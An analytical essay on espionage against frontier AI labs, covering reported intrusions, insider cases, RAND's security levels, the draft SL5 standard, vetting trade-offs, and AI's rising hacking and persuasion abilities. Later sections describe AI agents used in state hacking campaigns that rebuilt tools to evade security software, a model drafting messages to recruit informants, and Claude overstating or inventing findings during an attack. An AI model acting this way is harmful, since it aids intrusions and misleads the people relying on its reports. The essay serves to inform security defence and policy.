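The best-known outside intrusion into a frontier lab happened in early 2023. The New York Times reported in July 2024 that a hacker had got into OpenAI's internal messaging systems and taken details of its technology from a forum where employees discussed their work. The hacker did not reach the systems where OpenAI builds and stores its models. Executives told the staff and the board in April 2023 but did not tell the public or the FBI because they believed the hacker was a private individual with no ties to a foreign government. Aschenbrenner, who still worked at OpenAI, sent the board a memo arguing that the company was doing too little to stop China and other adversaries from stealing its secrets.

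The theft was small, but the thief got into a forum that a state would want to read. Researchers use such a forum to explain things they may never write up properly, including what failed and why. Someone with a year of access could pick up some of the know-how that stolen documents usually leave out.

OpenAI has also disclosed that in 2024 SweetSpecter, a group it suspects is based in China, sent phishing emails to OpenAI employees while posing as a ChatGPT user who needed help. The attachments contained software for taking over the reader's computer. OpenAI said its defences had stopped the emails from reaching staff at their work addresses. The security company Proofpoint has described another phishing operation, in which the attackers posed as an Anthropic executive. Phishing takes little effort, so these attempts are good evidence of interest in the labs but don't help much in judging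 whether anyone got in.

North Korea has placed people in American companies on a much larger scale. Its IT workers use stolen or borrowed identities to get remote jobs, while accomplices in the United States keep the company laptops running so the workers appear to live there. In June 2025 the Justice Department said workers in one set of schemes had got jobs at more than 100 American companies. They mostly wanted to earn money for the North Korean government, but in one case they also took restricted military data from a Californian defence contractor that develops AI-powered equipment.

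None of these workers is publicly known to have worked inside a frontier lab. But the scheme is a partial exception to the rule that placing an agent takes years. The state trains a large pool of programmers, who apply for thousands of jobs and accept whichever ones they are offered, so each new placement takes only weeks or months. Getting hired would be harder at a lab that expects researchers to work in the office and hires on personal reputation. A lab's contractors and software suppliers may be easier targets.

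### Has anyone stolen a frontier model?

The International AI Safety Report, an assessment of advanced AI supported by many governments, found no publicly confirmed theft of model weights as of December 2025. Neither prosecution described here has changed that. Ding's convictions concern data-centre technology, and OpenAI has seen no sign that Alfozan took any weights.

Weights have also leaked after developers gave them to outsiders. In March 2023, about a week after Meta began giving approved researchers its LLaMA model, somebody posted the weights on a public forum. In January 2024 the chief executive of Mistral, a French AI company, confirmed that an employee of one of its customers had leaked a version of an older model. Nobody had to get past the developer's security in either case. The files then spread publicly, whereas a state would keep a stolen model to itself.

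The lack of confirmed thefts is therefore weaker evidence than it may seem. Let *p* be the probability one would have given, before looking at the record, that a state had stolen a frontier model's weights, and *d* the chance that such a theft would have become public by now. If nothing has become public, the probability falls to

*p*(1 − *d*) / (1 − *pd*).

Suppose *p* is 30 per cent. If *d*, the share of such thefts that become public, is one half, the lack of public reports lowers the probability to about 18 per cent; if *d* is only one in ten, to about 28 per cent. Nobody has good figures for either number, but *d* is probably not high. A copied model still works for its owner, so nothing is visibly missing, and a company that discovers a theft may have legal and commercial reasons to keep quiet.

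### How much goes unseen?

Jacob Coxon, a researcher who left Anthropic in September 2026, said he was 90 per cent confident that China has spies in the labs. Paul Triolo, an analyst of Chinese technology policy, criticised the claim.

A high figure is not absurd, because very little has to be true for the claim to be correct. If *N* people work at the labs and each has an independent probability *r* of reporting to Chinese intelligence, the chance that at least one does is

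1 − (1 − *r*)^*N*.

With 10,000 employees, the chance of at least one source reaches 90 per cent when *r* is about one in 4,300, or two or three people in all. Such a source might be a junior employee who has never seen a training method worth stealing. So Coxon's claim could be true even if China were learning almost nothing, and it does not imply a 90 per cent chance that China can take whatever it wants.

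Nobody outside an intelligence service knows *r*. A competent spy looks like any other colleague, even to someone who worked at a lab and may have noticed lax habits that outsiders cannot see. The prosecutions do not support such a high figure either. Ding is the only Chinese citizen in these two cases, and the court found too little evidence that he meant to help the Chinese government when he took the files.

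On the other hand, the people who end up in court are probably the careless ones. Ding stored his employer's secrets in an account with the same employer and advertised his experience at a public event. Alfozan, if he is guilty, returned to a bug that security staff had already found and left a spare one in a printer room. CBS News reports that prosecutors found notes suggesting that he planned to collect his devices before leaving the company. He was about to go on two months' leave. If OpenAI had checked the room two weeks later, it might have found nothing.

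Detection also takes time. Among the Americans in Herbig's study who began spying between 1990 and 2015, about half spied for at least a year. If spies in AI labs last as long, about half of those who began at the end of 2025 would still be undetected now. The true share could be higher, because Herbig's figures include only people whom the authorities eventually identified. A count of known cases is therefore least complete for the most recent years, when AI labs have been most worth spying on.

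Companies and prosecutors now have more reason to report what they find than they did a few years ago. OpenAI told neither the public nor the FBI about the 2023 intrusion, but in 2026 it took its evidence to the FBI within days. The FBI now calls protecting American AI one of its highest counterintelligence priorities, and the US Department of Justice announced Alfozan's arrest with statements from the FBI's director and the Director of National Intelligence. If investigators had caught dozens of spies in the labs, some cases would probably have reached court by now. But investigators could still be secretly watching a few suspects to see who they meet, and spies nobody has noticed would not appear in court records.

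## Can AI labs be secured in time?

OpenAI found the recorder in its conference room within two days, but a patient intelligence service would be harder to stop than one employee with a circuit board. In the timing model, L is the date by which a lab can stop a particular state. Estimating L requires working out what adequate security would involve and how long the labs would take to build it.

### RAND's five security levels

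Each of RAND's security levels corresponds to a class of attacker, so a lab at SL3 should be able to stop OC3 attackers. Each level includes all the measures of the levels below it.

| Level | Whom it should stop | Typical measures |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | Staff need more than a password to log in; the lab updates its software regularly |
| SL2 | Professional hackers looking for easy targets | The lab keeps weights on servers, never on laptops; outsiders review its security |
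| SL3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders | Staff use the weights only through software that makes copying difficult; sensitive actions need several people's approval |
| SL4 | Most ordinary operations by leading state agencies | Hardware limits how fast data can leave the weight store; the lab occasionally tests employees' integrity |
| SL5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states | The lab keeps weights on a completely isolated network and supervises everyone who has physical access |

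RAND asks for two independent layers of security at SL3, four at SL4 and eight at SL5. If an attacker has a 30 per cent chance of getting through each layer, the chance of getting through *n* independent layers is 0.3^*n*, which is 9 per cent for two layers, about 0.8 per cent for four and less than 0.01 per cent for eight. Insiders are dangerous partly because one person's access can defeat several layers at once, so the layers are no longer independent. For example, an administrator might be able to both approve a transfer and switch off the alarm.

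The lab also has to defend every route to the weights, since stopping hackers doesn't make up for a gap in physical security. Suppose a lab has a 98 per cent chance of blocking each of the 38 attack techniques on RAND's list. If those chances are independent, the lab has a 0.98^38, or about 46 per cent, chance of blocking all of them, and a state that could try every technique would have about a 54 per cent chance of succeeding.

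The experts RAND consulted largely agreed on SL1 and SL2 but disagreed deeply about the top levels. Some thought the SL3 measures were enough against any attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder a top-priority state operation. They also disagreed about how many people should have access to the weights, and some wanted to cut the number to the low tens. So L would be uncertain even to someone who knew exactly which defences a lab had installed.

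### How secure are the labs now?

Lisa Thiergart co-leads the SL5 Task Force, a non-profit that brings together security specialists from AI labs, government and data-centre companies. In her May 2025 talk *Security*, she estimated that most frontier labs were just finishing SL2 and moving towards SL3. She thought a few might have started on parts of SL4 and that some were much further behind. This was her impression from dealing with the companies, which don't publish their levels.

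Fifteen months later, the AI Futures Project still put Anthropic and OpenAI below SL3, because it thought current AI agents could get past their defences. The labs had presumably improved their security in the meantime, but a lab can do that and stay at the same level, because the level depends on what attackers can do. Measures that would have stopped a criminal group in 2025 may not stop the same group with better tools.

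For *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025), the American consultancy Gladstone AI interviewed over 100 specialists, including lab researchers, intelligence professionals and people who had run hacking campaigns for states. It found "severe vulnerabilities" in the security of frontier AI. According to TIME's *Every AI Datacenter Is Vulnerable to Chinese Espionage, Report Says*, Gladstone concluded that neither the labs nor their data centres could keep a capable state from stealing model weights. It also worried that American data centres depend on Chinese-made components, which China could use for spying or deliver late. Interviews like these can't show how often anyone has exploited the weaknesses they reveal.

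The labs have published little about how they train and monitor their staff. In July 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had restricted discussion of sensitive projects to approved employees, put fingerprint scanners on some rooms and blocked all internet connections except those specifically authorised. Two months earlier, Anthropic had announced a stricter security standard for its most capable model, which required two people to authorise access to the weights and limited how quickly data could leave. But in its policy at the time, Anthropic did not promise protection against states that had singled it out or against sophisticated insiders, which are the attackers a lab would face in a serious infiltration attempt.

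Other companies had promised less. Sella Nevo, lead author of RAND's report on weights, pointed out in the 2025 essay *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* that Google DeepMind planned only SL2 for models that could substantially help someone cause mass casualties. RAND's SL2 does not cover insiders at all. Nevo also found that OpenAI had committed to no concrete security measures, even for models that made biological or chemical terrorism significantly more likely. Companies can do more than they promise, and OpenAI evidently did, but they can easily drop voluntary measures that get in the way.

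### Why would the strongest security take years?

A lab could make many security improvements quickly. *Securing AI Model Weights* (Nevo, Lahav et al., 2024), the RAND report that introduced the levels, estimates that most of its urgent recommendations would take about a year if a lab made them a priority. The lab would move all copies of the weights to a few monitored systems and give fewer people access. It would also start an insider-threat programme, which looks for signs that an employee may be stealing, and pay outsiders to attack it as a real enemy would.

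They gave five years as an example of how long the measures needed against the most capable states might take. They didn't break down this rough figure, but they named several of the slow steps. A lab would need completely isolated networks for training and research, as well as hardware that can run a model without releasing its weights. SecurityWeek's *AI Weights* explains that such hardware would decrypt the weights for use but never let the decrypted version out. Someone has to design, test and manufacture it before a lab can install it.

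Another slow step is to physically limit the speed of the connection between the weights and the outside world. Copying two terabytes of weights over a connection limited to one megabyte a second would take about 23 days, which gives a security team time to notice. The same connection could still carry roughly 250,000 tokens of text a second to customers. Some of RAND's experts considered such limits an extremely useful defence, but others thought they would not work and would badly hamper legitimate use.

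Nevo's 2025 essay proposed a national sprint to get the work done in two to three years. The White House would coordinate it, and the work would fall into five areas:

- **Software:** government agencies would help labs find flaws in their code and replace insecure parts.
- **Hardware:** the government would share its anti-tampering technology, pay for research into safer chips and trace where components come from.
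- **Personnel:** agencies would develop vetting for people with sensitive access and protect staff who receive threats.
- **Facilities:** the government would build small pilot data centres, then full-scale ones for tens of billions of dollars.
- **Shared operations:** intelligence agencies would warn labs about threats and stage realistic attacks on them every quarter.

Nevo wants the country to have the option of SL5 without having to use it straight away. This avoids slowing research before the protection is needed, but it also means that somebody has to recognise when SL5 is needed and switch it on before a foreign intelligence service has taken what it wants.

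One part of the problem may take less time than RAND suggested in 2024. RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026), published in August, says that proven technology is good enough to build data centres that protect models against advanced states. The design includes data diodes, which let data travel in only one direction. But these centres are for inference, or running finished models. A lab would still need somewhere safe to train its models and experiment with them. In RAND's *Safeguarding the Future in the AI Era* (2026), an interview from July, Nevo says RAND has given the US government and the labs its recommendations for highly secure data centres. The labs or the government would still have to pay for the centres and build them.

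### What does the SL5 Standard add?

RAND described what SL5 should achieve, and the SL5 Task Force has begun to write the specifications. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) focuses on work that must start years in advance, such as constructing buildings, procuring chips and setting up a vetting system. The first draft, from March 2026, adds requirements to a catalogue of security controls that many high-security organisations already use.

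In the draft, the lab's core research network has no connection to the internet. It contains "weight enclaves", each confined to a single building, where only tested and digitally signed code may run. AI models that devise their own experiments and human researchers can try out ideas more freely on the rest of the network. All of this takes place in rooms built to US government standards for secret intelligence, with soundproofing, shielding against radio signals and normally no windows. Two authorised people must be present at all times, and these precautions would make it much harder for an employee to leave a recorder behind a television.

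Security on this scale would change how a lab trains its models. Companies sometimes spread training over several sites, which have to exchange large amounts of data. Under the draft, any data above an enclave's outgoing limit would have to travel on encrypted drives, and Thiergart and colleagues accept that this may make such training infeasible. Current chips also lack some of the protections they want. On Nvidia's Blackwell chips, for example, protecting a model's memory depends on a separate processor. A lab that wants better protection has to persuade the manufacturer to include it while the next chip is still being designed.

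The draft is mainly for a lab approaching fully automated AI research. Thiergart and colleagues argue that by then a model's value will come more from the research it does inside the lab than from serving customers. If so, cutting the model off from the internet would sacrifice less of its value just as its theft became most damaging. The lab would still lose revenue from its best model unless it found a safe way to serve customers. In her 2025 talk, Thiergart listed whether that is possible at SL5 as an open question.

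The Task Force wants labs to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029, and to put it in place within six months of deciding to. MATS, a programme that trains AI safety researchers, says the team is already prototyping mock SL5 data centres with frontier labs. OpenAI's head of security and Anthropic's deputy head of security contributed to the draft, but this doesn't commit either company to following it.

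Some of the problems have no known solution. An attacker could plant harmful material in a lab's training data, and Thiergart and colleagues say the best available defences are insufficient against sophisticated adversaries. They require labs to hold outside data in a separate area until it has passed screening, but they admit full protection needs a research breakthrough.

### Why is know-how harder to protect than weights?

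Even a lab that secured its weights perfectly could lose the methods behind them. A connection that takes 23 days to transfer the weights could transfer a two-page description of a training method in a few thousandths of a second. A researcher could also memorise the description and leave the lab with it.

In July 2026, Brass-Gershovich and colleagues extended RAND's scale to algorithmic insights, with five levels of protection against their 44 attack techniques. The first two levels are ordinary good practice. A normal company could probably manage the third, which involves classifying information, dividing up the network and running an insider-threat programme. The fourth and fifth involve isolated rooms, government-standard vetting and restrictions on researchers' travel and communications. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues expect these measures to fundamentally change how a lab works, and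 think some may be impossible without government help.

Know-how is hard to protect because a lab has it in many places at once, and a thief needs access to only one of them. Researchers work at home and discuss their work at conferences. A lab's AI tools can also leak it, if a coding assistant that has read everything answers a question from someone who should not know the answer. The experts thought even amateurs could exploit some common weaknesses, such as exposed passwords and former employees.

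The main defence is compartmentalisation, which means giving each person only the information their work requires. Suppose a method has five parts, a lab has five research teams, and a spy has an independent 20 per cent chance of finding a source in each team. If every team knows the whole method, the spy's chance of getting it is 1 − 0.8^5, or about 67 per cent. If each team knows only a different part, the spy needs a source in all five, and the chance falls to 0.2^5, or about 0.03 per cent. But researchers often make progress by combining ideas from different teams, and compartmentalisation makes this harder. Thiergart thinks the extreme compartmentalisation of American government programmes would reduce the labs' productivity too much.

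A lab can also choose different security levels for its weights and its insights. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues describe a company that aims for level four for its weights but only level two for its insights, because it thinks spies are more interested in the weights. If Aschenbrenner is right that insights need protection first, this choice would leave them exposed.

### Why does rapid growth make security harder?

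Labs have been adding thousands of employees, whom their colleagues do not yet know well. Suppose a lab grows from 3,000 to 6,000 people in a year while a tenth of the original staff leave. It has to hire 3,300 people, so 55 per cent of its staff at the end of the year have worked there for less than twelve months.

Thorough checks then create a long queue. The number of people waiting at any time equals the number hired per year multiplied by the length of each check in years. If a check takes three months, about 825 of those recruits are waiting. If it takes eight months, roughly what a top-secret clearance took in the United States in 2024, the number is 2,200. The lab can leave them idle, give them non-sensitive work, or let them start the job before the check is finished, as the British bomb project did with Fuchs.

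The 300 people who left are another problem because they know what the lab was working on, and many will join competitors. California, where most American frontier labs are based, generally does not enforce contracts that forbid employees to work for a rival. The draft SL5 Standard includes post-employment restrictions for people with the most sensitive access, but those people would still have the knowledge they gained at the lab.

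Building data centres without strong security can also make them hard to secure later. *Accelerating AI Data Center Security*, by the AI policy think tank IAPS, says that companies are building data centres at an unprecedented rate and that these are not on track to be secure against advanced states. Designers can plan shielding and isolated networks into a new building, but Thiergart and colleagues warn that labs cannot add such features at short notice. A lab may therefore later have to rebuild any large data centre that opens without them, or stop using it for its most sensitive work.

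Tighter security also slows research. Aschenbrenner thought it worthwhile to work at 90 per cent of the normal pace, which would set a lab back about 1.2 months over a year. If a theft would wipe out a seven-month lead over China, the slowdown is worthwhile when it reduces the chance of that theft by more than 1.2/7, or about 17 percentage points. An individual company has less reason to accept it. If an American competitor is only a month behind, the company would lose first place through the same slowdown, even if no one ever tried to steal from it. Nevo calls this a race to the bottom, and adds that a company bears only part of the damage from theft or sabotage. Each lab might therefore accept strict security if all of them had to, but refuse to adopt it before the others.

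### Whom can a lab afford to turn away?

Stricter vetting could keep out some spies, but it would also deprive the labs of people they need. MacroPolo, an American think tank, studied researchers who published papers at NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, in 2022. Of the top researchers working at US institutions, 38 per cent had earned their undergraduate degrees in China and 37 per cent in the United States. Thiergart thinks the labs cannot replace their foreign technical staff in the time available, and that American clearance procedures are too slow for the industry.

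Excluding people by nationality would also be a poor way of catching spies. It would have kept out Ding but not Hall or Greenglass, who were Americans. A rule aimed at Chinese citizens would have missed Alfozan, who has not been convicted of anything.

Even a good check on individual employees produces many false alarms when spies are rare. Suppose three of a lab's 10,000 employees secretly work for a foreign state, and a check detects two of them while wrongly flagging 2 per cent of everyone else. It would flag about 200 innocent people and two spies, so a flagged employee would have roughly a 1 per cent chance of being a spy. That may justify a closer look or a temporary limit on access, but not dismissal, let alone prosecution.

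A proposal published by Just Security, an online law and policy journal, would make vetting depend on risk. The draft SL5 Standard similarly sorts people into five sensitivity tiers based on what they can access. Employees in the lowest tier get basic checks, while the lab also interviews those in the top two tiers and their referees. Monitoring increases with access, and only people in the highest tier may enter the most sensitive areas without an escort. This concentrates the effort on the people who could do the most harm, but a company can't search an intelligence agency's files. Thiergart and colleagues call their scheme the strongest feasible private version of government clearance, but leave open whether it is strong enough.

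The US Justice Department's China Initiative showed how a broad hunt for Chinese spies can go wrong. The department launched it in November 2018 to counter economic espionage and other threats from China. The initiative included serious cases, such as the one against Xu Yanjun, the Chinese intelligence officer who targeted GE Aviation and was later sentenced to 20 years in prison. But prosecutors also charged academics with failing to disclose Chinese funding or affiliations. A judge acquitted Anming Hu, an engineer at the University of Tennessee, in 2021, and prosecutors dropped their case against Gang Chen of MIT in January 2022.

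MIT Technology Review counted 77 cases with about 150 defendants under the Justice Department's China Initiative in December 2021. Nearly 90 per cent of the defendants were of Chinese heritage, and about a quarter had been convicted. Only 19 of the cases included a charge under the Economic Espionage Act. Those not convicted were not necessarily innocent, because some cases were still pending and some defendants were in China, where American police could not arrest them. The Justice Department ended the initiative in February 2022 after a review, saying it had created a harmful perception of bias.

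The damage to recruitment may have lasted longer. *Caught in the Crossfire* (Yu Xie and colleagues, 2023) surveyed about 1,300 scientists of Chinese descent working in the United States, most of them academics. Forty-two per cent were afraid to conduct research there, and 61 per cent had thought about leaving. People who felt threatened may have been more likely to answer, so the true shares could be lower. Still, researchers who leave for Chinese labs can legally take years of experience with them. If vetting drives away enough people who would never have spied, China could gain more from their departure than it would have gained from the spies that vetting keeps out.

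### What has the US government done?

Nevo thinks that nobody is likely to build a highly secure AI data centre without government support, but the US government's responsibilities are still unclear. American Security Project's *Securing U.S. AI Infrastructure* (June 2026) points out that the government has not designated data centres as critical infrastructure. As a result, no federal agency is responsible for analysing new risks to them, coordinating with the industry and leading the response to an attack.

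The Trump administration has since set up a Super Intelligence Force, which has 120 days to report. If its report leads to something like Nevo's sprint and work starts in early 2027, the tools for SL5 would be ready between early 2029 and early 2030. Sooner than that, the report could settle who is in charge, and the government could require every American lab to adopt the one-year measures at the same time, so that none loses ground to the others.

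In November 2026, the month after Alfozan's arrest, the Justice Department set up its own task force. Prosecutors can deter some people who might volunteer to spy, and can remove a spy whom investigators have found. They can do much less about an intelligence officer who stays abroad, and a prosecution usually begins after the material has been stolen. If the task force repeated the mistakes of the China Initiative, it could also make honest employees less willing to report an approach, for fear of becoming suspects.

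### Will security arrive before the deadline?

The table compares several estimates of L with the earlier forecasts of D, the state's deadline. The last four columns give the years between L and D, which are negative where security comes too late. The table also includes the one-year measures because they are the quickest improvement, although they would not stop a top-priority state operation.

| Security work | Ready | D = end of 2027 | D = mid-2028 | D = mid-2030 | D = mid-2050 |
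|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RAND's urgent measures, one year from the end of 2026 | End of 2027 | 0 | 0.5 | 2.5 | 22.5 |
| Nevo's sprint, two to three years from the end of 2026 | End of 2028 to end of 2029 | −1 to −2 | −0.5 to −1.5 | 1.5 to 0.5 | 21.5 to 20.5 |
| SL5 Task Force's target of 2028 or 2029, plus six months to switch on | Mid-2028 to mid-2030 | −0.5 to −2.5 | 0 to −2 | 2 to 0 | 22 to 20 |
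| RAND's five years, from the end of 2026 | End of 2031 | −4 | −3.5 | −1.5 | 18.5 |

If the AI Futures forecast from November is right, no route to SL5 is fast enough, because even a five-year route counted from RAND's 2024 report would end in 2029. The Institute for Security and Technology's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce* also says that, on the default path, labs will probably not reach SL5 before AI research is automated. The SL5 Task Force is campaigning for faster action, so it has a reason to stress the danger, but its target dates support the claim unless automation takes until about 2030. If the deadline is 2050, the labs have plenty of time, but they may not use it.

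A state that starts infiltrating a lab at the end of 2026 and needs one year would get in at the end of 2027, before any of the SL5 dates. Its spy might already hold a trusted position when the stricter rules take effect. The lab would have to recheck people who have had access for years and revoke it for some of them. Managers may be reluctant to do this to their best researchers while competing with other labs.

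Partial security can make a state's task harder before SL5 is ready. If a lab cuts the number of people with access to the weights from 1,000 to 30, most of the people a state might recruit, or who might volunteer, could no longer help steal them. If copying the weights requires two people's approval, a state with one insider has to find another or combine the insider with a hacking operation, which takes longer. A delay of several months could make the state miss a deadline in late 2027 or 2028. The same measures would do much less to protect a training method that hundreds of people already know.

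## Does better AI make infiltration faster?

In the timing model, faster AI progress brings the deadline D closer, but it may also shorten the lead time P. If both shrink by the same number of months, faster progress leaves a state that starts late no worse off. Similarly, a security measure that delays a spy by six months achieves little if AI saves the spy six months elsewhere. Most of the measurements concern hacking. The evidence on recruitment consists of one well-documented operation and one large study of persuasion, neither of which targeted people who work at an AI lab.

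### How fast are AI models improving at hacking?

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, tracks a version of METR's time horizon for cyber tasks, set at an 80 per cent success rate. According to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, the institute estimated in November 2025 that the horizon was doubling every eight months (growth of about 2.8 times a year), and in February 2026 it revised this to every 4.7 months (about 5.9 times a year). AISI then tested Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, and both did much better than either trend predicted.

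It is unclear how much better the models are, because both completed nearly all of AISI's longest tasks. Only six tasks take an expert eight hours or more, and the longest takes 12. AISI also limits each attempt to 2.5 million tokens, which lowers the scores. Without the limit, the models succeed too often for AISI to calculate a time horizon.

Cyber ranges, which are simulated company networks, come closer to a real operation. One of AISI's ranges, "The Last Ones", has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. In April 2026, Mythos Preview became the first model to finish it, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*. AISI then spent months building a harder range, Zero Energy, which simulates a company doing sensitive commercial research and has no deliberately planted way in. Two OpenAI models solved it the first time AISI used it,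 according to AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (December 2026).

| Range | Model | Runs that reached the goal |
|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones | Claude Opus 4.6 | None (16 of 32 steps on average) |
| The Last Ones | Claude Mythos Preview, April version | 3 of 10 (22 steps on average) |
| The Last Ones | Claude Mythos Preview, later version | 6 of 10 |
| The Last Ones | GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 |
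| Zero Energy | GPT-5.6 Sol | None |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed runs |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 |

Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI began releasing in September. A thousand GPT-6.2 Astra runs would cost $168,000, well within the budget of the criminal gangs in RAND's OC3 class. A state short of expert hackers could pay for AI to do some of their work.

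Several features of the test made it easier than breaking into an AI lab. AISI switched off the models' safeguards, and nobody was watching the network for intruders. Mathur adds in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* that a setup error let the models reach internal systems that AISI had meant to keep out of reach at the start. The security company Irregular tested GPT-6 Astra separately, and its *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* (2026) reports no successful attacks on fully hardened targets. The model scored 52 per cent at evading detection, against 51 per cent for its predecessor. This lack of progress matters more for espionage than for a quick theft, because a spy who wants to stay in a network for a year needs to go unnoticed.

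Peter Haigh of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) also cautioned in Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities* that the results don't show that a model could evade a capable security team. But he thought the newest models could probably break into some British organisations by themselves.

### What have states done with these abilities?

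In November 2025, Anthropic reported that hackers had used its programming tool, Claude Code, against about 30 organisations, including large technology companies. Fortune (2025) reported that Anthropic had "high confidence" that the hackers worked for the Chinese state. According to SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Says Claude AI Powered 90% of Chinese Espionage Campaign*, the attackers got into only a small number of their targets.

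Even if AI did 90 per cent of the work, the campaign was not necessarily ten times faster. If people still do a tenth of a year's work at their old speed, an operation takes at least five weeks, plus any time spent waiting for a victim to make a mistake.

Outsiders could not check much of Anthropic's account. The company did not identify the victims (SiliconANGLE, 2025). Dan Tentler, a security researcher, told Ars Technica he didn't believe that attackers could get so much more out of the models than everyone else. Anthropic admitted that Claude had overstated its findings and sometimes invented them, so the attackers had to check its work. The company also had a commercial interest in showing how capable its product was. None of this means the campaign didn't happen, but Anthropic is the only source for the 90 per cent figure.

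Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) describes later cases in more detail. A group with apparent links to Russian intelligence targeted more than 20 organisations, mostly in Ukraine and the rest of Europe. Its AI agents, models that carry out long tasks with little supervision, rebuilt its hacking tools whenever security software recognised them. The group also stole a complete software kit for a drone's vision system and spent only several days working out how the product was built.

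Criminals in the same report moved even faster, with one group going from first access to bulk theft at a software company within hours. A hacker connected to the group broke into a software supplier and took data belonging to about 200 of its customers. In the industrial cases described earlier, going from access to theft took months or longer, but those spies were looking for particular secrets, while the criminals took whatever they found. Anthropic chose the cases in its report because they were notable, so they don't show how long a typical operation takes.

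A state also needs a model that will do the work. Companies such as Anthropic and OpenAI train their models to refuse it, and they ban the accounts they catch, which is a problem for an agency that wants to work unobserved for months. The agency can avoid this by using an open-weight model, whose weights anyone can download. AISI found in 2025 that such models lagged the frontier by 6 to 10 months on cyber tasks, and the gap later narrowed. Haigh expects open-weight models to reach the level of the Zero Energy results during 2027, according to Diario TI's *GPT-6.2 Astra supera la prueba de ciberataque más difícil del Reino Unido*. A state with strong AI companies of its own might have a model that capable sooner. The labs therefore have at most about a year's head start in using models at this level to find and repair their own weaknesses.

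### Can AI recruit a spy?

The September report also describes an operator in China who looked for informants among Uyghurs in Syria with possible access to Uyghur units in the Syrian army. The operator collected messages from over 100 WhatsApp groups and used Claude to pick out people who seemed approachable, for instance because they were short of money or had lost faith in their cause. Claude drafted messages to them in Syrian Arabic and translated their replies as they came in, because the operator didn't speak the language. The operator offered some targets money for information.

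Anthropic thinks, with low confidence, that the operator was a contractor for Chinese state security. It doesn't report that anyone agreed to spy. Claude refused some requests, including one for help with covert interrogation. The clearest gain was that one person did work that would normally need an analyst, a translator and someone who knew the region. In another case, a Chinese office that collected intelligence on religious groups used AI to do work that had once taken many teams of analysts.

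This would save a state less work when it looks for informants at an AI lab, because the researchers mostly speak English and their names are on published papers. A state would gain more from using AI to work out which employees are unhappy, in debt or worried about relatives abroad. It could do this for thousands of employees at once, and repeat it whenever the labs hired more people.

A state has to choose carefully which lab employees to approach, because any of them might report it. Suppose one employee in 1,000 would agree to spy and one in 20 would report the approach. A state that approached 1,000 people could expect one recruit and about 50 reports. The reports would alert the lab long before the recruit became useful. If AI could identify a group in which one in 20 would agree, the state could approach 20 people and expect one recruit and one report. Nobody has shown that AI can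 identify potential recruits that accurately.

AI might also be able to talk someone into helping. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner et al., 2026) compared AI models with human persuaders in four experiments, covering 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people. The study came from AISI, the University of Oxford and others. In the first three experiments, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, chatted by text with a persuader, and rated it again. They weren't told whether the persuader was human or AI.

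AI raised agreement by about 13 points compared with a chat about a neutral topic. Elite debaters, four of them world champions, raised it by 8.3 points, professional canvassers by 6.9 and members of the public by 4.7. The debaters had chosen the issues and done about eight hours of paid preparation. Coaching with the AI that had beaten them did not help them significantly.

Much of AI's advantage came from how much it wrote. It made about 37 factual claims per conversation. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited it to human speed and message length, it made 12, and its lead over the coached debaters disappeared. Inaccurate claims persuaded people about as well as accurate ones.

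In the fourth experiment, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Compared with the neutral chat, AI raised the average donation by 21.3 pence, and professional canvassers raised it by 6.6 pence. But when the researchers contacted participants again months later, AI's effect on opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and its effect on donations was no longer detectable.

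An AI researcher who agrees to spy risks prison, may give up shares worth millions of dollars, and has to keep going for months, with time to change their mind. A chat that persuades a stranger to give away 21 pence is therefore weak evidence about recruiting a spy. A long message full of facts may also be the wrong way to approach someone who is deciding whether to trust the sender. Hackenburg and colleagues point out that AI's advantage over human strangers in persuasion may not extend to people the listener already knows and trusts, such as Greenglass's wife, through whom he was recruited.

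AI may help more with placing people in remote jobs. Anthropic reported in August 2025 that North Korean workers had used Claude to get through job interviews and then do the work. This removes part of the training a state would otherwise have to provide.

### Can AI help labs catch spies?

AI could also shorten the background checks that make vetting so slow. The boldest claim comes from the Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency, which runs background checks for most of the US government. *AI is taking background checks from 'months to hours,' clearance agency says* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reports on the agency's plans. In it, Mark Nehmer, an agency official, talks about speeding up parts of the process rather than the whole check, with AI making many "little tiny decisions" and passing the result to a human.

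The remaining parts then determine how long the check takes. Suppose an eight-month check consists of five months of gathering and reading records and three months of interviews and decisions. If AI cut the first part to a few hours, the check would still take three months. In the earlier example of the growing lab, about 825 recruits would still be waiting, down from 2,200.

Overbaugh told Congress in *Overbaugh Written Statement* (2026) that the agency's backlog of initial investigations had fallen by 65 per cent to about 100,000 in January. That drop came before Nehmer's claim in June 2026, so it cannot be evidence for the savings that the agency announced as an aim that month. The agency's record with technology is also poor. The Defense Department had expected to finish a new computer system for background checks in 2019, but repeated delays were still holding it up in February 2026,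 according to GAO's *Personnel Vetting* (2026).

A private lab would gain less, because it still couldn't search government files. A one-time check also misses anyone a state recruits later. According to the progress report *FY26 Q1 Personnel Vetting QPR*, the US government has enrolled its national security staff in continuous vetting, which repeats automatic checks while they are in the job, and plans to extend it to low-risk staff in the 2027 financial year. These checks may reveal an arrest or a sudden debt, but would probably miss private messages to a foreign official.

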